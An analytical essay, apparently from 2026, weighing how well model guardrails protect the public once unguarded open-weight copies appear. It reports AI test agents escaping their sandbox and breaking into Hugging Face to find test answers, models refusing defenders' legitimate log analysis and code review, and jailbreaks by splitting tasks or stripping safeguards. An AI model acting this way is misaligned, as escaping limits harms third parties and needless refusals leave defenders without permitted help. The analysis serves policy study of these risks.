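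Defenders might also have found some of those flaws without Mythos. Axios noted in June that researchers could already find many of the same bugs by other means, and that the security company Aisle said its AI agents had beaten Mythos in several tests. Attackers could use such methods too, and guardrails on the strongest models would then not protect the public from all of those flaws.

In October 2026, security researchers reported two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. They had audited it with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches*, and PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October. Word of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit them before sites were fixed. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation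 and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK had seen no reports of mass exploitation.

By then, anyone had been able to download GLM-5.3 for almost eight weeks, so attackers could have searched PHP with a strong unguarded model. Defenders probably found the flaws first, but not by much. Their head start helped, but it was too short for them to finish finding and fixing critical flaws. Mythos Preview was more than six months old, and nobody had yet found and fixed these two in some of the most widely used software on the web.

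The PHP flaws were among many that came to light that month, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits his earlier claim that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked as an open-weight model in April. He had pointed out that GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos's level and that little seemed to have changed more than a month after its weights were released. By the end of October he still largely held that view, but he was nervous about it and no longer sure "fine" was the right word.

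Lambert's evidence fits the opposite conclusion just as well, because the absence of a disaster after a delay doesn't show what would have happened without the delay. By the time GLM-5.3 came out, defenders had been working with Mythos Preview for almost five months. If GLM-5.3's first weeks were quiet because defenders had already fixed many of the flaws it could find, the delay protected the public, and a leak in April would have done more harm. If they were quiet because turning a flaw into an attack is hard anyway, the delay mattered less.

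Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, point out that publishing a fix can make a flaw easier to exploit, because it shows attackers where the flaw is, often before users have received the update. They used GLM-5.3 to build attacks on Firefox from published fixes. They recommend that developers keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, and ship them faster.

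### How much a few months are worth

Suppose a new closed model can find 1,000 flaws in widely used software. Defenders start using it on launch day, and every three months they fix half of the flaws that remain. If an equally capable unguarded model appears after $L$ months, the share of flaws still open is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{L/3}$$

With no guardrails there is no lag, and attackers start with all 1,000 flaws open. A three-month lag leaves 500 open, and a six-month lag leaves 250. If distillation cut the lag from six months to three, it would double the number of flaws open to attackers, but half of the original 1,000 would still be closed.

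At this rate, each month distillation cuts from the lag leaves about 26% more flaws unfixed when the copy appears. Even a two-week delay like Zhipu's gives defenders time to fix about a tenth of the remaining flaws.

The result depends heavily on how fast defenders work. The table shows the share of weaknesses still open at three hypothetical speeds.

| Lag | Half fixed every 3 months | Half fixed every 12 months | Half fixed every 5 years |
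|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 months | 50% | 84% | 97% |
| 6 months | 25% | 71% | 93% |

Real software would not follow such a neat curve. Defenders probably find the easiest flaws first, and an attacker with a similar model would look for the same ones, so the last quarter may be less dangerous than its size suggests. But an attacker may need only one flaw. Programmers keep adding new flaws, and some organisations take years to install updates or never do. An average speed is therefore a poor guide to the risk at a hospital with old computers, which may be as exposed after six months as it was on the first day.

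### Harms that defenders cannot patch quickly

Delaying attacks on software prevents those that would have happened during the lag and makes later attacks less successful, because defenders have fixed some of the flaws by then. Most of that second benefit disappears with biological weapons, because nobody can send people an update that makes them immune. Covid-19 vaccines were developed in record time, but Britain authorised the first one almost eleven months after the virus's genome was published. Their developers also knew which virus they were fighting. Defenders preparing for a weapon that doesn't exist yet have to rely on general measures, such as better disease surveillance and stocks of protective equipment, which governments tend to build up over years.

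The last column of the table is probably closer to this situation. If defenders need five years to remove half of the weaknesses, 93% of them will remain after a six-month lag. Some measures could move faster, such as getting DNA synthesis companies to screen their orders, but a few months is a short time for those too.

The lag in biology may be no longer than in hacking. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both cyber and biology tasks. If the risk of an attack is the same every month once people have an unguarded model, a six-month delay removes six months of that risk but does little to reduce it afterward. Keeping the ability out of the copy would therefore do much more to protect the public from biological weapons. But in the chemistry experiment by Kaunismaa and colleagues, guardrails removed only about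 a third of what the student model gained.

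## What it takes to misuse an unguarded copy

Once an unguarded copy is public, guardrails on the original protect people only from misusers who can't use the copy or would rather not. A misuser needs money, hardware that can run the model, and enough skill to turn its output into an attack. They may also worry about getting caught. Lack of money now stops almost nobody, and people who can't afford to buy the hardware can rent it. Lack of skill still stops many people, though the newest open-weight models require less skill to misuse.

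### The price of a run

When UK AISI tested open-weight models in July 2026, it compared prices as well as abilities. The table shows the cost of a 100-million-token run on its simulated company network and the cost per task on shorter exercises, counting only exercises that both models in a pair solved every time.

| Open-weight model | Network run | Same run on the closed model | Per solved task | Per solved task on the closed model |
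|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | $85 (Opus 4.6) | $6.12 | $15.17 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | $85 (Opus 4.5) | $0.28 | $12.50 |

These figures are rough, because UK AISI used the developers' advertised prices but ran the open-weight models through other hosts. A cheap run is also worth little if it fails, and DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far through the network as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leader in hacking even when it was new. But even if a run cost ten times more, $460 instead of $46, the price would do little to deter someone who hopes to steal thousands of dollars.

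Spending more doesn't fully make up for using a weaker model. Baptista and Chen report Zhipu's results from a timed test of attack development. GLM-5.3 had finished 105 tasks after two hours and 130 after six, while Mythos 5 had finished 181 and 247. The extra four hours added 25 tasks for GLM-5.3 and 66 for Mythos 5. An attacker who can only get GLM-5.3, the open-weight model, may therefore reach the limits of what it can do well before running out of money.

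### Firefox exploits for $1,000 each

The best evidence on what a serious attack requires comes from the Firefox experiment by Ament and colleagues at Epoch AI. Mozilla publishes fixes for Firefox in its source code before users receive them in an update. The researchers gave GLM-5.3 only the information that was public when each version came out, and up to 48 hours to build an attack in an offline copy of the environment. To succeed, the model had to make a web page that read a file from a visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker without the visitor clicking on anything.

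GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a separate, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after the researchers reported it. Similar attacks on Chrome failed, although the team spent around $100,000 on them.

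The $1,000 per exploit leaves out the preparation. The Firefox work cost more than $100,000, and the six successful attacks account for only about $6,000 of that. A criminal could skip some of the rest, such as the experiments that made the offline environment realistic, but would still have to pay for some failed attempts. If an attacker needed the whole $100,000, each of the six exploits would cost about $17,000. That would deter most individuals, though not a well-funded gang. But only one person has to pay for the preparation. If that person sells or shares a working setup, everyone else can attack the next version for about $1,000.

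Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart write that exploiting unreleased fixes used to take significant time and expertise, or special access to leading models. That access was special partly because of guardrails. In an earlier study, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox fixes, and it built working exploits from eight of them. Anthropic's public models could also build some exploits, but only with their safeguards off. GLM-5.3 therefore gave the public some ability to build exploits that Claude's guardrails had blocked.

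### Hardware and rented hosting

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Stored at four bits each, they fill 1.4 terabytes. Just to hold them in memory, someone would need 44 gaming graphics cards with 32 gigabytes each or 18 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each. Data-centre chips usually come in servers of eight, so the buyer would need three servers. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, the 24 chips would cost $720,000.

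Few people who want to misuse a model can spend that much, but they can rent the chips instead of buying them. At an assumed $3 per chip per hour, the three servers would cost $72 an hour, or about $3,500 for the 48 hours that GLM-5.3 had in the Firefox test. A patient person could also run the model from a computer's ordinary memory, which is much slower. At ten tokens a second, a million tokens would take more than a day. That speed is tolerable for a few questions but not for a long attack.

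Hardware also becomes less of an obstacle as small models improve. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards matched the best models from a year earlier, and sometimes more recent ones. If that pattern continues and also holds for hacking, a gaming computer could run a model as capable at hacking as Fable 5 by the middle of 2027.

Most misusers will find it easier still to pay a company that already hosts the model. The host can screen requests, keep records and close accounts, and its terms will normally forbid illegal use. But it can enforce those terms only if it looks for violations. Ament and colleagues triggered no safeguards at any of the providers they used, including Zhipu. They had described the work as a security exercise, but a real attacker's requests would otherwise have looked the same.

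Zhipu planned to offer GLM-5.3's most sensitive cyber functions only to verified users, but it can enforce this restriction only on its own service. Someone whom one host turns away can try a less careful host, or rent chips and run the model themselves. The company renting out the chips may never see a prompt.

### How much skill remains necessary

Getting past the safeguards on an open-weight model now takes little skill. The simple techniques that Fasano and colleagues tried on GLM-5.3 worked most of the time, and *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost of removing the model's safeguards altogether at about $1,200. Misusers can also learn from one another. Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint told Axios in June that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy GLM-5.2 was to jailbreak. Some had got the model to explain how to bypass its own limits.

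Writing the exploit used to take rare expertise. Anthropic says reverse engineering, or deducing a flaw from its fix, was historically the step most limited by a shortage of experts, and thinks AI has largely removed the shortage. Mythos Preview used 21 fixes to the core of Windows to build eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. It had all eight within 18 hours, according to SecurityWeek, whereas Microsoft's updates typically take seven days to reach 90% of an organisation's managed computers. The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours not weeks to build exploits* quotes the study's conclusion that a lone operator can now do a month of this work "in a single afternoon" for a few thousand dollars.

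GLM-5.3 can do some of the same work. Vonk reports that in Anthropic's tests it built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts at ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. One Anthropic researcher left it working on a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour supervising. It found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read a visitor's files. The short supervision time is a little misleading because the supervisor was a security researcher. A beginner might not have known which part of the browser to target or whether the result was real.

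A working exploit is only part of an attack. SecurityWeek notes that turning Anthropic's Windows exploits into a real campaign would take further work. Lambert says an attacker using the Firefox exploit would also have to set up a website and get Firefox users to visit it. A thief then has to find something valuable in the stolen files and turn it into money without being caught.

Models can do part of that work too, though not yet reliably. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, which would annoy an expert and might cause a beginner who doesn't notice to fail.

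People can also buy the skills they lack. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe describes a criminal economy with brokers who sell access to networks, services that move money, and markets for attack tools. Saxe argues that no single task holds most of this economy back, but that a privately run AI agent helping with many tasks could transform it. If so, tests of exploit writing alone could overstate what a beginner gains from an unguarded copy and understate what an established gang gains.

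Biological weapons are different because the remaining work is physical, and cheap computing doesn't make it easier. A copy can give instructions, but somebody still has to obtain materials and carry out laboratory procedures that often fail when inexperienced people attempt them.

### The risk of getting caught

Someone who misuses a closed model leaves a record with the developer, such as the 30 days of traffic that Anthropic keeps. The developer can use this record to find an attacker who got past the classifiers and warn the victims, possibly before the attack is complete. No developer can do this for a copy running on private hardware, which UK AISI describes as "beyond monitoring".

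Renting hardware leaves payment records, but a criminal can use stolen payment details, as the distillers' suppliers allegedly did. The attack also leaves evidence, such as victims' logs and transfers of stolen money, and police catch some criminals who never used AI. A private copy mainly removes the chance to discover the misuse before it does damage, when discovery is most useful.

Some misusers may therefore prefer a weaker private copy to a stronger model they could jailbreak. Guardrails still provide some protection in that case because they push the misuser towards the weaker tool, but this protection shrinks as the copies get stronger.

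### What threat reports show about offenders' choices

Developers' reports show that serious offenders have used guarded models. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who used its programming agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. In November it reported that a group linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 targets. According to OSS Malta's *AI-Fueled Cyberattack*, the group got past the safeguards by splitting its plan into tasks that each looked harmless, and it automated most of the intrusion.

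Offenders use open-weight models too. Google's threat intelligence group reported in November 2025 that Russian military hackers had attacked Ukraine with malware that got its commands from a Qwen model. The security company Cato Networks had found criminals selling chatbots under the name WormGPT, one built on the closed model Grok and another on the open-weight Mixtral. In August 2026 Axios reported that the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government. That attack may not have involved an open-weight model, because open-source agent software can also run on closed models.

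Counts of these cases are poor evidence of which kind of model offenders prefer, because a developer can report only the misuse it sees on its own servers. If every criminal using Claude switched to a private copy of GLM-5.3 tomorrow, Anthropic's reports would show misuse falling. Investigators at a victim's company might find the stolen files and the malware, but they often can't tell which model wrote it. The companies that publish these reports also have a financial interest in how readers see the threat. Anthropic benefits when open-weight rivals look dangerous, and security companies benefit when people worry about threats of any kind.

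The cases show that offenders sometimes choose a guarded model even when they can get an unguarded one. The state-linked group could have used open-weight models in 2025 but deceived Claude instead, probably because it wanted the stronger model. Open-weight models were then six to ten months behind in cyber skills. Offenders also use open-weight models before these match the best closed ones. The Qwen model used in the attack on Ukraine was far from the leading model of its day.

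### Which misusers guardrails still hinder

Guardrails have the least effect on a state that owns a copy, because it has its own engineers and hardware and no provider to hide from. The original model's guardrails limit such a state only until it has the copy, and after that only through any abilities the copy lacks because answers were blocked. State hackers without a good enough copy may still use a guarded model, as the 2025 campaign shows, which gives the developer a chance to catch them.

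An organised criminal group can treat the costs above as business expenses. It can hire one capable person, rent servers and spread the cost of a working setup over many victims. Guardrails hinder it until a comparable open-weight model appears, and after that only on jobs that need the newest closed models. Breaking Chrome is still one of those jobs. GLM-5.3 could not do it for $100,000, and a group that wanted to try with Mythos 5 would first have to get past the safeguards or into the vetted programme.

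Guardrails most hinder people who act alone and have little skill. When they ask a familiar app for something harmful, they get a refusal or a weaker model's answer. To get further, they have to find an unguarded model, connect it to the right tools and recognise when an exploit has failed, and many who are acting on impulse or curiosity won't make that effort. This protection lasts only while unguarded copies are inconvenient to use. A website that offered one through a simple chat window, without screening users, would remove most of it. The sellers of WormGPT also tried to offer an unguarded model that was easy to use.

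### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that critics of open release should measure its marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with closed models or older technology such as search engines. A model that explains how to write a phishing email adds little if the explanation is easy to find online. The paper found that the research of the time was not good enough to estimate the size of this risk.

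The same reasoning applies to guardrails. Let $N(g,c)$ be the number of people able to misuse a given ability, where $g$ is 1 if the original has guardrails and $c$ is 1 if an unguarded copy is public. Guardrails then keep the ability from

$$N(0,c) - N(1,c)$$

people, while releasing the copy gives it to

$$N(1,1) - N(1,0)$$

more people. Suppose that 1,000 people want to misuse a new model. Without guardrails all of them can. With guardrails, 50 find a way past. Then an unguarded copy appears, and 200 of the 1,000 have the means to run one that is good enough for their purposes. If the two groups have no members in common, 250 people can now do harm. If all 50 are also among the 200, the number is 200. The true figure is probably nearer 200, because someone clever enough to jailbreak the original can probably run the copy as well.

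| | No public copy | Unguarded copy public |
|---|---|---|
| Original without guardrails | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Original with guardrails | 50 | 200–250 |

These invented numbers support both sides of the dispute. The copy multiplies the number of capable misusers by four or five, so its release does serious damage, but the guardrails on the original still stop at least 750 people. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) takes a warning from the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies to mean that nobody can now restrict powerful hacking abilities to people with good intentions. That may well be true, but the restrictions could still be worth having, because keeping an ability from most misusers is much easier than keeping it from all of them.

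The top row shows that the copy adds nothing when the original has no guardrails, so the marginal risk of a release depends on what other developers do. This is a problem when many companies release models, because once one good unguarded copy is public, a second of the same strength adds almost no risk, and its developer can truthfully say so. If every developer waits for someone else to go first, the public stays protected, but a developer that expects a rival to release next week has little reason to wait.

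Counting people also treats all misusers as equally dangerous. The next table divides the same 1,000 people by type and gives each type an invented amount of harm per person. It uses the upper figure of 250 people who can still misuse the model.

| Misuser | Number | Harm each | Still able | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone people with little skill | 800 | 1 | 60 | 740 |
| Members of criminal groups | 190 | 10 | 180 | 100 |
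| State hackers | 10 | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 3,700 in all | 250 | 840 |

Here guardrails stop 75% of the people but prevent only 23% of the harm, because the people they stop are the least dangerous. This fits hacking reasonably well, since skilled groups probably do most of the damage, but it fits biological weapons poorly, since one successful person could kill a great many people. Against a danger like that, stopping several hundred unskilled people may matter a great deal, even if each had only a tiny chance of success.

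### Lambert's reconsideration

Nathan Lambert was talking about marginal risk when he claimed that an open-weight Mythos in April would have been "more or less fine". He expected a leak to cause more incidents and to look "more like an acceleration than a step change". He contrasted this view with warnings such as podcaster Rob Wiblin's that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got Mythos. Still, Lambert had written in Interconnects that he found an open-weight Mythos a more nuanced case than those behind earlier alarms about open models.

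After October's wave of critical flaws, he wrote that he should have defined "fine". He thinks the software industry faces an expensive, forced change in how it works, and that people who hadn't expected turbulence would not call that fine. He now gives more credit to AI safety researchers who predicted instability but not collapse. He still expects people to cope, if imperfectly, and notes that the chaos so far has mostly affected those who run large digital products.

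October's events are weaker evidence for either side than they seem. A surge in reported flaws may mean that defenders are searching harder, which is how the PHP flaws were found, and Lambert doesn't trace any of the month's attacks to an open-weight model. His earlier point that there was "little public evidence" of change after GLM-5.3's release has the same weakness as the threat reports. A gang that runs a private copy has no reason to tell anyone, and its victims may never find out.

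Whether an unguarded copy accelerates existing attacks or brings a step change depends on who starts misusing it. If they are mostly gangs that already break into companies, they will do so faster and more often, and defenders will face more of a familiar problem. If they are mostly people who could not have attacked anyone before, defenders will face attackers whom nobody was watching and who go after targets that professional criminals would not have bothered with.

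## What guardrails cost defenders and other legitimate users

Guardrails also stop people who mean no harm. Security staff take malware apart, reproduce attacks and search their own systems for weaknesses, and their requests for help can look exactly like an attacker's. Until an unguarded copy of the model exists, refusing everyone at least keeps that help from attackers. Once one exists, attackers can download it, while defenders who rely on the original still get refusals. If guardrails then burden only people who obey the rules, they do more harm than good, because they slow down defence without slowing down attacks.

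### The Hugging Face case

The best-known example involves Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and datasets for download. In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger internal research model on ExploitGym. *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) describes this test as 898 exercises in turning real software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI (2026) later explained that it had reduced the models' refusals and left out the classifiers that protect its public products to measure the models' full ability.

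According to a technical report by OpenAI, the models, working as agents, reached the internet on 8 July through an unknown flaw in Artifactory, the software that supplied them with code packages. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. On 10 July one agent found credentials for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset. Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

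Hugging Face noticed the intrusion through its own monitoring, which uses language models to sort security alerts. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, staff first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions using leading models behind commercial interfaces. The providers' guardrails blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands and exploit code. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own servers and finished in hours what would usually take days.

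At that point Hugging Face didn't know who had attacked it. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day and made its role public on 21 July.

Accounts differ on which models refused. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's longer account of 27 July named Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". OODA Loop's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* says OpenAI's models refused too. Hugging Face's first disclosure mentioned "providers", which fits that claim, but the evidence that Anthropic's models refused is much stronger than the evidence that OpenAI's did.

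OODA Loop also credits GLM-5.2 with helping to contain the agent. Hugging Face describes the blocked work as log analysis, so the refusals delayed the investigation. The company didn't link them to any further damage. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research arm, writes that switching models delayed the response. Hugging Face didn't say in its disclosure how long the delay lasted.

Privacy was another reason to prefer GLM-5.2. Hugging Face calls it a "second benefit" that no attacker data or stolen credentials left its systems. Privacy can't have been the deciding reason, since the staff first sent the material to outside providers. But it would have been a good reason to use a local model even if Claude had completed the task, and Hugging Face now advises defenders to have one ready for both reasons.

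### What Ng and Talos conclude from it

Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the online course company Coursera, argues in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026) that open-weight models make defence easier. A closed model had carried out the attack, other closed models had failed to help the victim, and an open-weight model had succeeded. Ng accepts that models should refuse clearly criminal requests, but beyond that he would rather make people use AI responsibly than try to make the tool itself safe.

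The first part of Ng's argument is weak. The attacking models had their guardrails off, so the attack is hardly evidence against guardrails. OpenAI concluded in its technical report that the guardrails in its public products would have identified the activity as unsafe, though it was judging its own product. The attack also didn't involve a copied model. The case does support the rest of Ng's argument, because a company under attack lost the help of some of the best models on the market.

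In *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, Ng describes a similar experience on his own team. He asked Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to review the security of OpenWorker, an open-source AI agent he had just released. GPT-5.6 Sol mapped out possible attacks and then stopped, while Fable 5 proposed handing the work to a weaker model. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 completed the review. Such a refusal does have a security benefit, though Ng writes that he can't think of any. OpenWorker's code is public, so an attacker could submit it with the same request. But the benefit is small if Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 will review the code for the attacker too.

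Talos calls the time that defenders lose to refusals a "safety penalty". It thinks the penalty used to be worth accepting because closed models were so far ahead, but that open-weight models have now made up most of the gap in reasoning. It wants each organisation to decide for itself what its AI may do. One proposal is a gateway that detects when a closed model refuses a request and sends the request to a less restricted model the organisation controls. Another is for companies in the same industry to pay for a shared model.

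Talos goes too far when it writes that attackers face none of this penalty. An attacker who has to use GLM-5.3 because Fable 5 won't help gets a weaker tool, which failed against Chrome. Talos is more convincing when it argues that most defenders are unprepared. Hugging Face could switch to an open-weight model quickly because hosting such models is its business. A hospital or a water company would have to find the hardware and expertise to run one in the middle of an attack.

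All three have commercial interests. Hugging Face depends on open models, Ng promotes an agent that runs on them, and Cisco sells security products. Even so, Hugging Face's conclusion was the mildest. It wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

### How often guardrails block legitimate work

Complaints about refusals are common, but few sources measure how often refusals happen. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders face high refusal rates but gives no number. Сизов (2026), in *Дослідники з кібербезпеки незадоволені обмеженнями у Fable від Anthropic*, quotes Valentina Palmiotti of IBM's X-Force security team, who said that Fable 5 rejected even a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, another security veteran, said that asking for secure code was enough to trigger the switch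 to a weaker model. Willison could not get Fable 5 to proofread his article about the Hugging Face attack.

These stories show that the guardrails misfire, but people rarely write about the requests that went through. Anthropic's figure, that fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions involve a fallback, has a different weakness. It covers all users, and most of them never ask about security. Let $s$ be the share of sessions that involve security work, $f_s$ the share of those that the classifiers flag, and $f_o$ the share they flag among all other sessions. The overall rate is

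$$f = s f_s + (1-s) f_o$$

If 3% of sessions involve security work and the classifiers flag 90% of them, those sessions add only 2.7 percentage points to the overall rate $f$. That rate could stay below 5% while almost every security professional ran into the guardrails. These inputs are invented, but Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the safeguards on the company's public models "block most cyber work" and that the company is still trying to reduce mistaken blocks on secure programming.

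Researchers have measured wrongful refusals more directly in biology, where *RefusalBench* found that Kimi K2.6 refused most harmless prompts and Grok 4.20 refused hardly any. How often scientists are wrongly refused therefore depends heavily on which model they use, and the problem isn't confined to closed models from US companies. Security teams could produce comparable figures by auditing their own refusal rates, as Talos advises, and publishing the results.

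Better classifiers can solve only part of the problem. Suppose 1,000 people submit exploit code for analysis and 10 of them intend to use it in an attack. If their requests are identical, a classifier that uses only the text has to block all 1,000 or allow all 1,000. To do better, the developer needs information about who is making each request.

### Who gets vetted access

Vetted access uses identity checks to help developers tell honest users from attackers. Suppose a guardrail blocks 1,000 people, of whom 990 are honest and 10 are attackers. If identity checks then admit 900 of the honest people and one attacker, the number of honest people blocked falls from 990 to 90, while nine attackers remain blocked. How well this works in practice depends on whom the developers admit and how quickly.

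OpenAI and Anthropic already had such programmes when the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, only after the break-in. Anthropic's programme was free to join, but its published rules at the time covered only its Opus and Sonnet models, so approval might have helped Hugging Face with Opus but not with Fable.

Anthropic and OpenAI started with different access policies. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, only about 40 organisations were getting access, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026) puts the number at about 50 and reports that it grew to roughly 200 in June. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced a much wider programme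 for thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, with automated identity checks. OpenAI argued that no company should decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. But it gave its least restricted model at the time, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to a smaller group of vetted organisations and researchers.

Anthropic moved towards OpenAI's approach in October, when it opened its Mythos models to a wider group in three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the rules.

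| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | User limit | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | None by default | 2 days |
| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development | Organisations | 75 | 2 weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

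An individual needs a paid Claude plan and government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must give its legal name, address and registration number, and confirm that it protects its accounts against theft. The Red Team tier also requires background checks on staff and evidence of security work, such as professional certificates or a redacted test report. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application to the top tier.

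Hugging Face's log analysis would now fall under the lowest tier. But even a two-day decision is slow for a company that has just discovered an intruder, so defenders need to apply in advance. Anthropic also warns that approved users may still run into blocks on permitted work.

Vetted users still face a privacy problem. Anthropic requires most members to let it keep their data so it can look for misuse, and OpenAI may restrict its more permissive models for customers who want no data kept. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control. Until then, a company that doesn't want stolen credentials on someone else's servers has good reason to run its own model.

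### Who is left out

Independent researchers can join only Anthropic's lowest tier, which excludes exploit development however good their record is. A small testing firm without an industry accreditation or similar proof must be at least a year old and employ two testers with offensive security certificates. Firms that do security work for clients need separate approval for each service, and Anthropic doesn't yet accept products that let customers prompt the model themselves. The limits on these firms also affect small businesses, which often hire an outside firm because they have no security team of their own that could apply.

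Programmers like those on Ng's team may not think of themselves as security professionals. Anthropic says that nobody needs its programme for everyday tasks such as reviewing code, but Ng's experience suggests that the classifiers sometimes interfered with such tasks last summer. The programme doesn't help biologists, because approval leaves the biology safeguards in place.

Foreign defenders can apply, and Anthropic accepts passports and national identity cards. By June it had extended Mythos access to organisations in 15 countries. But the US government helps decide who enters the top tier, and it can suddenly cut off access to a US model, as it did when it suspended Fable 5 that month. Stan (2026) reports in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* that roughly 100 security leaders called for a reversal, arguing that the ban deprived defenders of a tool while GLM-5.2 took its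 place. A defender abroad who has downloaded GLM-5.2 doesn't need the US government's permission to keep using it.

Admitting more people would reduce these gaps but also let in more attackers, whether through false documents, stolen accounts or dishonest employees. Developers can avoid part of this trade-off by giving people the results of a model's work without letting them direct it. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that enterprise customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code and return a list of flaws with suggested fixes. Customers can't ask the scanner for an exploit. In October, Anthropic (2026) began offering regular free scans to open-source projects, which would suit a project like OpenWorker. But a code scanner can't read attack logs, so it would not have helped Hugging Face.

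OpenAI has also tried to reach defenders who have less money. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services. In August, the company introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber for vetted defenders. The model is designed to refuse fewer of the riskier requests that can serve both attack and defence, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*.

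### How far vetted access answers the objection

Defenders can use an unguarded copy too, which people overlook when they claim that guardrails burden only the law-abiding. The table shows the best help each group can get if nobody finds a jailbreak.

| Situation | Attackers | Vetted defenders | Other defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrails | Newest model | Newest model | Newest model |
| Guardrails, no unguarded copy | What the guardrails allow | Newest model | What the guardrails allow |
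| Guardrails and an unguarded copy | The copy | Newest model | The copy, if they can run it |

Guardrails combined with vetted access give some defenders a better model than attackers have, an advantage nobody would have without guardrails. Defenders without vetted access are level with attackers if they can run the distilled copy, but fall behind if they haven't prepared to run it or their employer forbids it. So the objection applies only to the defenders who fall behind.

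Vetted defenders have made good use of their advantage. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that Project Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Many were in software that other people use, so the fixes can protect small firms that would never qualify for Mythos. But Anthropic acknowledged in October that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

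The advantage that vetted access gives defenders also shrinks as copies improve. In November anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which attacks simulated networks about as well as Mythos 5. A defender whose best model was Mythos 5 was then barely ahead on that kind of work, and one still waiting for approval gained little from the guardrails on Fable 5. To keep defenders ahead, vetted access therefore has to include each new model soon after its release, as Anthropic now promises.

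Vetting users is a poor solution when a guardrail withholds something attackers can easily get elsewhere. GLM-5.2 will analyse an attack log for anyone, so Fable 5's refusal hardly hinders attackers. Making every hospital prove its identity before it can get this help adds delay for little benefit. Anthropic could relax the restriction for all users, provided attackers couldn't then get new exploits by disguising their requests as log analysis.

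## Whether the copying can be stopped or slowed

Slower copying would give defenders more time before an unguarded copy appeared. US developers spent much of 2026 trying to slow it by technical means. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of data that distillers harvest from Claude by about 90% to 99%.

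Nobody has yet shown that the cut weakened or delayed any copy. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights 23 days after Anthropic's announcement, and had probably collected most of its training data long before then.

### Recognising a campaign

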